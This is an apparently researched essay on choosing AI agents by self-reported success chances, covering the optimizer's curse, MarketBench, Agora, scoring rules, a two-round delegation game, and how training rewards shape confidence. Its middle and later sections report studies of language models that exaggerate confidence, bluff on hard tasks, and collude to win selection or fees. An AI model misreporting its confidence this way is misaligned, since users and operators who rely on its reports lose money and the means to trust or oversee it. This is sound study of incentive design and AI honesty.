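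## Choosing among agents by their stated chance of success

Votes, debates and panels run several models on the same question. Giving a task to the agent that states the highest chance of success beforehand uses less compute, because only that agent does the work. But the system then acts on one estimate out of many, and the highest estimate is the one most likely to be too high.

### Why the highest report overstates success

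Suppose each of five agents has a 0.6 chance of completing a task. None of them can judge this exactly, so each reports 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The reports are honest and average 0.6, so the agents have no overconfidence as a group. But at least one of the five reports 0.8 in 87% of cases, and the highest report averages

0.868 × 0.8 + 0.128 × 0.6 + 0.004 × 0.4 = 0.77.

An operator who believes the chosen agents' stated chances of success expects 77 successes in 100 tasks but gets 60. Adding agents makes this overestimate worse, since the highest stated chance averages 0.69 with two agents and 0.80 with ten.

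In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved more generally that the option with the highest estimate will disappoint on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, and this pattern still held after they corrected the paper's simulated figures in 2007. If one agent had a true chance of 0.8 and the other four had 0.3, with the same errors of up to 0.2, the best agent's report would always be the highest and would average 0.8, its true chance.

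Among five equally good agents, the error only misleads the operator about what to expect. If some agents' reports are noisier than others', it also leads to worse choices. Suppose one of the five is replaced by a better agent, which has a 0.7 chance of success and always reports 0.7. The system gives the task to a different agent whenever any of the other four reports 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. It then completes 62% of its tasks, the same share as if it chose an agent at random.

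Recalibrating each agent separately solves this problem. The four noisy agents succeed 60% of the time whatever they report, so their corrected score is always 0.6 and the better agent is chosen for every task. If there are too few labels to recalibrate each agent, an operator can pull each agent's estimates towards the group average, and pull the noisier ones further. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis based on this idea, according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog.

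### MarketBench

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) tested whether models can forecast their own success well enough to bid for work. It used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects with automatic tests for the fix. Six models, all since superseded, read each report and stated their probability of fixing the bug in one attempt and how many tokens they would need. Fradkin and Krishnan compared the forecasts with the results of actual attempts and turned each forecast into a bid in a simulated auction.

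| Model | Average forecast | Tasks solved | Auctions won | Profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 84.6% | $0.303 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 28.2% | $0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 29.3% | $0.064 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 5.3% | $0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 5.4% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 21.6% | $0.050 |

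Gemini and GPT-5.2 solved the same share of the tasks, but Gemini won about 16 times as many auctions. Only the two Claude models had better Brier scores than a constant forecast. The forecasts of token use were even worse. Gemini predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

GPT-5.2's low forecasts may partly reflect the forecasting prompt rather than poor self-knowledge. The prompt asked only about "one attempt" and did not mention that models could run tests, see the results and revise their work during the actual attempts.

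The models did not bid against one another. Each auction had one bidder and a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1. The model won if its bid was below the limit, and it then received the limit as payment if it solved the task or paid a $2 penalty if it failed. Its bid was the payment at which it would expect to break even:

(token cost + 2 × (1 − *p*)) / *p*,

where *p* is its forecast. Because the penalty is so large, the bid is below $1 only if *p* is above two thirds, which is why GPT-5.2, with an average forecast of 63.2%, hardly ever won. The effect of the forecast is easy to calculate for a model that solves 80.6% of the tasks and always states the same confidence, if we ignore token costs.

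| Forecast on every task | Bid | Auctions won | Expected profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9% | $0.15 | 85% | $0.06 |
| 80.6% (accurate) | $0.48 | 52% | $0.11 |
| 63.2% | $1.16 | 0% | $0 |

The overconfident model wins more often than the accurate one but earns less, because it accepts payments too low to cover its failures. But in the paper's simulation, Gemini earned the most of the six models, and its profit of $0.303 is hard to reconcile with the stated rules. If it failed on 19.4% of the tasks it won, penalties would have cost it about $0.33 per task and left a profit of roughly $0.05. It could have done much better only by avoiding most of the tasks it would fail, but its forecasts were worse than a constant forecast. The simulation may not have charged the full penalty, so Gemini's profit is weak evidence that overconfidence is profitable.

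The researchers also gave each model a summary of its record on the other tasks, including how often it had succeeded and how far off its forecasts had been. The average forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the 79.0% of tasks that the models solved, and ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.062. But average profit in the auctions barely changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082. The summary corrected the models' overall confidence but did little to help them predict which tasks they would solve.

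In a separate trial, the six models competed directly for 50 of the tasks. Each model stated its chance of success and its price. Software combined these into a score and gave the task to the model with the highest score. If that model failed, a different one made a second attempt.

| How the system assigned tasks | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Bids, first run | 29 |
| Bids, second run | 23 |
| Bids, after each model saw its own record | 28 |
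| GPT-5.2-pro chose the model | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 did every task | 24 |

Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the weak second run mainly to Gemini, which bid aggressively and won often but performed poorly, leaving fewer tasks for better models. One would expect this failure when tasks go to the agent that states the highest chance of success. But the two runs with bids had the same set-up and still differed by six tasks, as large a gap as any in the table, so the trial cannot show which way of assigning tasks is best.

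### Agora and recalibrated bids

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, recalibrate the agents' confidence before comparing it. In their system, a planning model splits a question into at most four steps, and the candidate models each state their confidence for every step. The first correction comes from labelled questions in public datasets and differs between groups of similar tasks. A second correction adjusts the result as the system learns which steps succeeded, where it can find out. The model with the highest bid gets the step, and its bid is

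*p*^*γ* − *β* × cost,

where *p* is the recalibrated confidence, cost runs from 0 to 1, and *γ* (at most 1) shrinks the differences between high confidences. The setting *β* controls how much cost matters. In the main tests it was 0.001, so cost did little more than break ties and the model with the highest recalibrated confidence nearly always won.

Each test had two candidate models. SciCode covers scientific programming, SPIQA has questions about figures and tables in scientific papers, and MathVision has math problems with images.

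| Accuracy (%) | Better model alone | Model chosen at random | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.5 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.1 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode | 44.2 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

Using the models' raw confidence, the auction did worse than the better model alone on four of the five tests, and on SciCode and MathVision it did no better than a random choice. After recalibration, it beat the better model on all four, though by only 0.2 points on SciCode. Recalibration also cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of the models, Grok 4.1, from 0.222 to 0.023.

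Some of the improvement over a single model came from causes other than the auction. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the question into steps raised the better model's accuracy to 70.0% without any auction. The system reached 71.9% only when it was told during the test which answers were right, and its accuracy without that feedback was 70.7%. The auction therefore added only 0.7 points in normal use. On AIME, a single answer changes accuracy by 3.3 points.

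SPIQA is the best evidence for the method, because the steps were fixed in advance and the two models had different strengths. Grok was better at finding the relevant figure (85.4% against 67.3%), while Qwen3-VL more often reasoned well about it. The auction gave Grok 81% of the searches and Qwen about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly the harder ones. But the labelled questions used for the first correction included some from SPIQA. The programming questions among them came only from competitions, not from SciCode, and the researchers blame that mismatch for the small gain on SciCode.

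### Why a Brier penalty does not keep reports honest

So far the agents have had no reason to exaggerate, but an agent does have one if it gains something from being chosen for the task. The gain might be a reward described in the prompt, a usage fee for the agent's owner or a reward in training (discussed in a later section). A Brier penalty, applied once the outcome is known, keeps reports honest only if the penalty is all the agent cares about.

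Suppose an agent's own estimate is *p*, and an honest report would fall just short of winning. If it reports *p* + *d* instead, it wins a benefit *b*. Inflating a report by *d* raises the expected Brier penalty by exactly *d*², so if the operator multiplies the penalty by a weight *η*, the agent's expected gain is

*b* − *ηd*².

Inflating therefore benefits the agent whenever *b* is greater than *ηd*². With *b* = 0.05 and *η* = 1, the agent gains by inflating by 0.2, which carries a penalty of 0.04, but not by 0.3, which carries a penalty of 0.09. The limit is √0.05, or about 0.22, so an agent with an estimate of 0.60 would exaggerate to beat a rival at 0.75 but not one at 0.85.

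A heavier penalty narrows this range but does not eliminate it. With *η* = 25, the agent will still inflate its report by up to 0.045. The agent gets the whole benefit as soon as its report passes the cutoff, but the penalty for a small exaggeration is tiny because it grows with the square of *d*. So for any finite penalty and any positive benefit, some agents are close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating.

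Exaggeration also lets the agent with the most to gain beat the one most likely to succeed. If the agent with a 0.60 chance of success gains 0.20 from winning instead of 0.05, it comes out ahead even if it reports 1.00 and takes a penalty of 0.16. A rival with a 0.75 chance that gains only 0.05 from winning will report no more than 0.97.

### Models that gain by being chosen

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this incentive. For each of 200 web searches, six agents offered documents, and the system used those from the two most confident agents. The agents were two copies each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers kept each agent's documents and original confidence fixed, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different rules. One version had no incentive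 and served as a control, because merely asking again changed the reports by an average of 0.185, up or down.

| Rule | Rise in confidence compared with no incentive | Unselected agents that moved above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | – | 0% |
| Benefit for being selected | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| Benefit and Brier penalty | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column covers agents whose original confidence was too low for selection. When nearly all of these agents report a number above the old cutoff, the cutoff no longer separates strong candidates from weak ones, and the system can still select only two agents.

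The Brier penalty cut the average exaggeration by two thirds, but perhaps only because the models did not work out which report would benefit them most. With the paper's listed selection benefit of 1 and penalty weight of 1, an agent gains from any exaggeration that gets it selected. In another test, the models could look up the expected payoff of each possible report. Under the same benefit and penalty, 75.3% of the unselected agents then moved above the cutoff. A penalty that seems to work on today's models could therefore fail on models that are better at calculating.

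To measure the damage, the researchers had software choose the most profitable report for each agent, then scored the final list of documents on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The score was 0.453 with honest reports, 0.328 with the benefit and the Brier penalty, and 0.274 with the benefit alone.

In that simulation, under the Brier penalty, the most accurate agents exaggerated most. DeepSeek had by far the best original estimates, yet its reports differed from them by 0.668 on average, compared with about 0.2 for the two Qwen models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that DeepSeek is more strategic, since the size of the change depends on how far an agent starts from the cutoff. An accurate agent competing with overconfident ones may have to exaggerate a lot to be selected.

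### Subtracting the benefit

One remedy is to take away whatever the agent gains from the decision. Boutilier (2011) worked out the theory in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In his example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain and will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance is high enough. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the ceremony moves.

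Suppose the mayor's cutoff is 0.40, the forecaster's estimate is 0.30 and the kickback is worth 0.05. Under an ordinary Brier penalty, reporting 0.41 instead of 0.30 adds about 0.012 to the forecaster's expected penalty but earns the 0.05 kickback. Under Boutilier's *compensation rule*, the mayor also deducts 0.05 whenever she chooses the hall. The deduction cancels the kickback, so only the penalty depends on the report, and the forecaster does best by being honest. Boutilier proves that any rule making honesty the best policy in this setting has the same form, a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. The mayor can keep her cutoff secret, as long as she promises to deduct the benefit of whichever decision she makes.

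But the forecaster may refuse to take part. Under the rule he can expect a penalty of 0.21 even if he is honest, and he might get the kickback without reporting. To be sure of his help, the mayor has to pay him enough that he never does better by staying out, which could be as much as his largest possible gain from one decision over another. Boutilier therefore recommends experts who have little at stake or who want the same outcome as the decision-maker. An operator who runs all the agents can require a report, but one who invites bids from other companies' agents has to pay, as the mayor does, to be sure they take part.

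Boutilier also suggests removing the sharp cutoff by choosing at random, with probabilities that rise smoothly with the reports. A small exaggeration then brings only a small gain, which under a Brier penalty weakens the incentive to exaggerate but does not eliminate it. For example, if each extra 0.01 of stated confidence adds 0.02 to the chance of selection, with *b* = 0.05 and *η* = 1, an agent does best by overstating its confidence by 0.05. The operator also has to accept that the system will sometimes choose an agent with a lower stated chance of success than another.

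### Audits and a charge for displacing rivals

The mayor finds out whether it rained wherever she holds the ceremony, but a system that assigns a task usually learns only how the selected agent did. Boutilier leaves this harder case to earlier work by Othman and Sandholm and by Chen and Kash. Suppose the operator deducts whatever an agent gains from being selected, but scores only the selected agent. An agent that honestly reports an estimate of 0.60 expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 if it is selected and none if it is not, so it will report a lower number to avoid selection. If the operator instead pays the selected agent a reward of 1 minus the penalty, the same honest report earns an expected 0.76 if the agent is selected and nothing otherwise, so the agent will exaggerate its estimate.

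Zhou, Zhang and colleagues avoid this with random audits that include unselected agents. If the system checks each agent's answer with a probability of 0.3, it divides the resulting score by 0.3, so the expected score is the same as if it had checked every answer. The audits require little extra work in their search test because every agent has already supplied its documents. When unselected agents have not done any work, auditing one requires it to attempt the task.

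Their method, *audited pivot scoring*, combines these audits with Boutilier's deduction and the Brier score. It also subtracts from a selected agent's score the value that its selection takes from the others, and adds a credit if its answer is right. Suppose there is one place and a rival reports 0.75. An agent that wins the place loses 0.75 points and gains 1 if it is right. If it estimates its chance of being right at 0.80, its expected gain from winning is 0.05, but if it estimates 0.60, its expected loss is 0.15.

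The charge makes the penalty for small exaggerations much larger. To beat the rival, the agent at 0.60 has to inflate its report by 0.15. The penalty for this is 0.15², or about 0.02, under Boutilier's rule, and audited pivot scoring adds another 0.15 to that penalty.

The researchers compared both rules with a plain Brier penalty and again let the models look up each report's payoff. Compensated scoring is their version of Boutilier's rule.

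| Rule | Average distance from the original estimate | Unselected agents that moved above the cutoff | Same selection as with the original estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules nearly eliminated exaggeration, and the simpler one selected the right agents more often. But the test was easy, because the models only had to find the largest number in a list of payoffs. The researchers did not test either rule without giving the models this list, so the results do not show that a model would become honest if a prompt merely described the rule.

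The agents' honest estimates were also inaccurate. Their Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 0.5. Discussion among the agents made the estimates better calibrated but less useful for ranking the agents. The Brier score improved to 0.198, but selecting by the new estimates lowered the document list's score from 0.453 to 0.364.

### How the remedies fail

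Both remedies require the operator to know exactly what an agent gains from being selected. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the operator misjudges this benefit by 5%. In their test, software chose the most profitable report for each agent. When the operator knew the exact benefit, both remedies always produced the same selection as honest reports. With the 5% error, compensated scoring did so about 15% of the time, and audited pivot scoring did so 46.5% of the time.

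The formula for exaggeration shows why such a small error matters. The benefit in the experiment was 1, so underestimating it by 5% leaves the agent a gain of 0.05. Under compensated scoring, this gain makes it worthwhile to inflate a report by up to 0.22, as in the earlier example. With one place to fill, the extra charge in audited pivot scoring reduces that limit to about 0.05.

Boutilier proves in general that an expert can gain at most 2*δ* by misreporting if the operator knows each benefit only to within a range of width *δ*. The limit falls to *δ* if the operator always uses the same point in the range, such as its lower end. With *δ* = 0.01 and a Brier penalty of weight 1, a limit of *δ* still allows an exaggeration of 0.1. But the harm to the operator is limited, because an agent that exaggerates by 0.1 can displace only a rival whose report is at most 0.1 above the agent's honest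 estimate.

An operator cannot subtract a benefit it does not know about, such as a fee the agent's owner earns for every token the agent uses or a customer the owner hopes to gain, so some incentive to exaggerate remains. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues prove that under a strict cutoff, even a tiny hidden benefit makes exaggeration profitable for agents close enough to the cutoff. Their proof also applies to their own method.

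Agents can also collude. Suppose one company owns both the agent with an estimate of 0.80 and its rival at 0.75. If the rival reports 0.25 instead, the winner's charge falls by 0.50, while the rival's expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.25. The company gains 0.25 at the operator's expense, although the agent with the higher estimate still gets the task. The paper lists collusion among the problems it does not solve, along with agents changing their answers, not just their stated confidence, to win.

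Checking agents only occasionally makes the payments vary more. When the system checked each agent with a probability of 0.1, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full checking in the search test, and 30 times as high in a second test on database faults. At that rate, it checked no agents in more than half of the rounds. The proof that agents do best by reporting honestly assumes that they care only about the average payment, so it may not hold for an agent whose owner wants to avoid large losses.

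### Human advisers who compete for clients

People who sell advice face a similar incentive. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which some volunteers sold advice to others. Overconfidence helped advisers sell. They were overconfident when each had their own customer and more overconfident when they competed for customers, even if some advisers were better than others.

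A *New Scientist* article by Peter Aldhous, quoted in *Convince with Confidence*, describes one of Moore's experiments. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weight from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers. They could see how confident each adviser was, but not the advice itself. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This stopped when each buyer could only take or leave the advice of a single adviser. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong before, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

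Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself allows a lot of certainty. Software that picks the agent with the highest stated chance of success doesn't discount high confidence in this way.

Competition may also change what advisers believe. In van der Weele and Schwardmann's experiment, reported in *Show me someone without an ego, and I’ll show you a loser*, people who could profit by persuading others became sincerely more confident, which made them more persuasive. A proper scoring rule cannot correct this sincere overconfidence.

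## Reporting confidence to a user who decides whether to delegate

The payment rules in the previous section need an operator who can pay, charge or audit the agents. An ordinary user of a single AI agent can do none of these things. She sees the agent's stated confidence, then either hands over the task or does it herself, and the agent's owner collects a fee whenever she hands it over. Only the owner's risk of losing her trust, and later fees with it, might keep the agent's reports honest.

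Economists call such reports *cheap talk*, because sending one message is no harder for the sender than sending another. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who has information a receiver needs, but who wants the receiver to act a little differently than she would choose. In their model, the sender reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in, and the reports carry more information when the two sides want similar things. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to match it, the sender wants her to choose a number 0.05 above it, and each side's loss grows as the square of the distance from its target. The most informative report she can rely on then distinguishes only three ranges: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, and above 0.47. If the sender wants her to choose a number 0.25 above the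 value, she can learn nothing from its reports.

An agent that earns the same fee for every delegated task is a more extreme case, because it gains from getting the task however small its chance of success. In a single encounter it would always report high confidence, and a user who knew this would ignore the report. Repeated dealings can help, because an agent may benefit from giving reliable information for a while to become trusted. But Sobel (1985), who showed this in *A Theory of Credibility*, also showed that the agent can later benefit from exploiting that trust.

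### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study this problem with a game of two rounds. In each round the agent gets a task that is either easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. It knows which, and reports either high or low confidence. The user then delegates for a fee of 0.10 or does the task herself, which costs her 0.50 in effort and always works. A completed task is worth 1.00 to her. (These numbers come from the experiments, and the theorems also cover others.)

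Agents differ in honesty and ability. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most fees over the two rounds. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one finds 20% easy, whether or not it is honest. The user starts with a belief about each trait and updates both. She sees an outcome only if she delegates, so an agent that reports low confidence and loses the task has no failure on its record.

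If the chance of success is *p*, delegating is worth *p* − 0.10 to the user, and doing the task herself is worth 0.50. She should therefore delegate when *p* is above 0.60. For a task worth *r*, an effort of *e* and a fee of *c*, the threshold is

1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

Suppose half the agents are honest, half are able, and every strategic agent reports high confidence whatever the task. Of 100 tasks, 50 are easy and 50 are hard. The user gets high-confidence reports on all the easy tasks and on the 25 hard ones that went to strategic agents. About 46 of these 75 tasks would succeed, or 62%, which is just enough for her to delegate. If only 40% of the agents were honest, the success rate would be 59%, and she would do every task herself, including those that honest agents could have done for her.

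### Why honest reporting breaks down

In an *equilibrium*, neither side can gain by changing its own strategy. Arghal and colleagues prove that strategic agents never report honestly in an equilibrium of this game. They start by supposing that the agents do report honestly and that the user knows it.

1. Every high report then comes from an easy task.
2. Easy tasks fail 15% of the time for able and less able agents alike, so the user puts a failure down to bad luck and changes neither of her beliefs.
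3. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and probably fail, at no cost to its reputation.
4. A low report would earn it nothing and would make it look less able, because less able agents get more hard tasks.

If the user initially sees a 50% chance that the agent is capable, a report of high confidence raises this to 80%, even if the task then fails, and a report of low confidence lowers it to 20%. An agent that bluffs by reporting high confidence on a hard task therefore earns a fee and improves its reputation, so honest reporting cannot last. The agent has even less reason to be honest in the final round, because it has no later fee to protect.

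Human experts also face the pressure in step 4. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models advisers who are reluctant to admit what they don't know because they care about looking competent.

(The proof leaves out equilibria in which both sides could do better in the final round. Some of those do allow honest reporting, but only where the agent earns the same whatever it reports.)

### When an agent always bluffs, sometimes bluffs or understates

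How much an agent risks by bluffing depends on how much the user already trusts it. Suppose she delegates only when the agent reports high confidence, and expects every strategic agent to bluff. If she starts out 90% sure that the agent is honest and 90% sure that it is able, she will keep delegating after a failure. A strategic agent then risks nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs on every hard task.

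If both beliefs start at 50%, one failure ends her trust and a success preserves it. Let *δ* be the weight the agent puts on the first fee and 1 − *δ* the weight it puts on the second. On a hard task, a bluff earns the first fee for certain and the second only if the task succeeds, for a total of *δ* + 0.15(1 − *δ*) fees. A low report gives up the first fee but secures the second, because she expects only honest agents to report low. That is worth 1 − *δ*. Bluffing pays more if

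*δ* > 0.85(1 − *δ*),

which means a *δ* above about 0.46. Agents that care this much about the first fee always bluff.

More patient agents bluff on about 65% of hard tasks for this user. They cannot always bluff, but if they never did, failures would look like bad luck again and bluffing would carry no penalty. Making such an agent even more patient does not lower the rate and changes only how often the user trusts the agent in the second round.

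In a narrow range of beliefs, the user trusts the agent so little that delegating on a high-confidence report ends that trust, even if the task succeeds. The agent then always bluffs if the first fee matters more to it than the second, and sometimes bluffs otherwise.

An agent could also understate its confidence on an easy task, but only if the user treated low confidence as at least as good a sign of an easy task as high confidence. Honest agents never understate their confidence, so the theorem requires the user to believe that fewer than half of agents are honest. Even then, the agent also bluffs on some hard tasks. Few users are likely to interpret confidence this way.

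### A model that knows its true chances

Arghal and colleagues put OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role. They gave the model its true chance of success, 0.85 or 0.15, so it did not have to estimate this itself. They told it that it would receive 0.10 if the user delegated and nothing otherwise, and instructed it to maximise its weighted total over the two rounds. The prompt also described the model as "STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and included the statement that a strategic agent's signal "need not match its true probability, in either direction". Before choosing a report, the model had to write down what it expected to earn from each option in each round.

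The researchers tried four values of *δ* and 25 combinations of the user's beliefs, with 20 attempts for each kind of task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It understated its confidence too rarely for the researchers to test the theorem about understatement.

| Share of hard tasks reported as high | *δ* = 0.05 | *δ* = 0.25 | *δ* = 0.45 | *δ* = 0.65 |
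|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure: model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| Trust survives a failure: theory | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A failure ends trust: model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |
| A failure ends trust: theory | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
| User distrusts the agent from the start: model | 38% | 50% | 46% | 53% |

The model bluffed more once *δ* passed the threshold, as the theory predicts for an agent whose reputation could not survive a failure. But it did the same when its reputation was safe. Its predictions about the user seem to have been too pessimistic. When she was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average, and when her trust was secure, it expected less than half of the next fee. It chose the report that paid more by its own estimates 95% of the time, excluding ties. A model that predicted the user better might therefore bluff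 more.

The last row is harder to explain as a response to incentives, because no report could earn a fee in those cases. The model may have misjudged the user there too, or it may have been playing the part of a "strategic" agent. Every version of the prompt included the payoffs, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the "strategic" label.

The rate also depends heavily on the prompt's wording. With four other prompts, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of the hard tasks, so 56% is the lowest of the five rates.

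### The same model on mathematics questions

In the second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered multiple-choice mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, and gave its confidence as any number from 0 to 1. The researchers collected 1,088 pairs of answers on 478 questions. In each pair, the model answered the same question once without the game and once within it.

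| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence in right answers | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy of answers at 0.90 or above | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers, and only 3.5 points from higher stated confidence. The doubling therefore overstates how much the incentive inflated the model's stated confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not find out why accuracy fell. It still fell when they shortened the game prompt, allowed longer replies, or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

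The change in the wrong answers matters more to a user. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by 0.285 when the model answered plainly and by 0.139 in the game. Recalibration could teach her to read a report of 0.90 or above as 74%, but it could not restore the lost separation. (Some of the loss may come from the extra mistakes, if the model was still sure of answers that it would have got right outside the game.)

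When the model's plain confidence was below 0.60, it reported 0.60 or more in the game 65% of the time. That rate looks close to the bluffing rates in the first experiment, but noise probably explains part of it. A model that happens to give an unusually low number once will tend to give a higher one the next time. Merely asking again also changed the reports in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' test of competing agents.

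### What the user loses

A user who delegates an easy task to an honest agent gets 0.75, which is 0.25 more than the 0.50 she would get by working alone. If she accepts a bluff, she gets 0.05 on average, which is 0.45 less than working alone. One accepted bluff therefore cancels the gain from almost two good delegations.

In the earlier example of 100 tasks, she would gain 12.5 if all the agents were honest. With 25 bluffs she gains only 1.25, which is 90% less. Suspicion doesn't help her, because she can't tell the bluffs from the honest high reports. If she turned down all 75 high reports, she would gain nothing.

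Arghal and colleagues applied the model's measured bluffing rates to the whole game. A user who believed every report lost 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew how often the agent bluffed, and responded as well as possible, recovered 29% of that loss but still lost about 48% of the possible gains. When 90% of the agents were honest and the user correctly put the chance of honesty at 90%, she could recover only 5% of the loss, because her best choice was usually to keep delegating.

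If every agent is strategic, a trusting user is better off without them unless at least 64% are able. As that share rises from zero to 100%, her loss falls from 562% to 36% of the possible gains. When more than 73% are able, a user who knows about the bluffing but underestimates the agents' ability does worse than the trusting user, because she turns away agents worth using.

These percentages depend on several choices in the game. About two thirds of the trusting user's loss falls in the second round, where the researchers assumed that every strategic agent bluffs instead of measuring the model's behaviour. The prices matter at least as much. If doing a task herself cost the user 0.80 instead of 0.50, she would gain 0.55 from an easy delegation and lose only 0.15 from an accepted bluff. The 25 bluffs in the example would then remove 14% of the benefit instead of 90%. The 68% figure therefore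 applies to one set of prices and is weak evidence of what users lose in practice.

### Users who check the work

A failed task in the game is worth nothing, and the user cannot try again. If she could instead spot a failure effortlessly and redo the task herself, accepting a bluff would give her 0.475 on average, only 0.025 less than working alone. Where checking is easy, as with a program that has good automatic tests, it protects her far better than doubting the confidence report.

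Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* that the interface should be designed around the user's choice between accepting and verifying. They treat the uncertainty an AI system displays as a signal that shapes how people come to rely on the system over repeated use. In a pilot study with 180 participants, they gave people feedback after each item and scored their decisions. People verified more often and, according to Arghal and colleagues, blindly accepted about half as many wrong recommendations.

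Arghal and colleagues object that this framework assumes the assistant always reports confidence in the same way. An assistant that benefits when users accept its answers might change its reports once they start to verify them, and the pilot cannot show how well the feedback would work in that case. Participants also learned, for every item, whether the assistant was right, whereas a user who delegates only some tasks does not learn how it would have done on the others.

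### Two rounds, two levels and a stated payoff

Arghal and colleagues use two rounds, with the second standing for everything that comes later. This gives reputation little chance to work, because a long record contains information that a single outcome does not. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) studied longer relationships in which a player announces what it will do and others see whether it keeps its word. They proved that a player can be very likely to break its word in only a limited number of periods, because each time it keeps its word against expectation, others trust it more.

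A failed task is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a broken promise, since honest agents fail too. If a less able agent bluffs on 56% of its hard tasks, it succeeds on only about 36% of the tasks for which it reports high confidence, compared with 85% for an honest agent. The user would notice this after a handful of delegated tasks. An able agent that bluffs at the same rate succeeds on 76%, and the user would need to delegate about 120 tasks to have an 80% chance of noticing, if she accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest agent. Relying on an agent's record therefore leaves able agents considerable room to bluff.

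The user in the game also never delegates just to learn about the agent and cannot commit in advance to dropping an agent whose results fall short of its reports. A real user could do both, and either would probably make bluffing riskier.

The restriction to two confidence levels seems less important, because the model still overstated its confidence when it could report any number, though the theorems about bluffing cover only the two-level game. In this version of the game, 94% of the model's reports were multiples of 0.1 and 56% were exactly 1.0, whereas only 10% of its plain reports were multiples of 0.1. Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts such coarse reports when interests diverge, but a prompt full of round payoffs might have the same effect.

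The main limitation of this evidence is the stated payoff. Both experiments used one model and told it that it was strategic and should maximise its fees. Without such instructions, the effect may be much smaller. The debaters in Prasad and Nguyen's study, who had no payoff for appearing confident, reported almost the same confidence whether or not their opponent could see it. But a company that earns money from each delegated task could put similar instructions in a system prompt that its customers never see.

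## How training rewards shape stated confidence

In the two-round delegation game, the prompt stated what the model would earn from a high report. Training can inflate a model's confidence even if the model has no plan to seek a reward and no information that one exists. In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several replies to a question, software gives each reply a score (the reward), and an update makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. If replies that sound certain score slightly better, they become more common with each update.

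### Right-or-wrong grading

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore expects 0.1 points from guessing and nothing from abstaining, so a model that always guesses gets a higher score than one that knows the same facts but admits when it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still state falsehoods confidently after training. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

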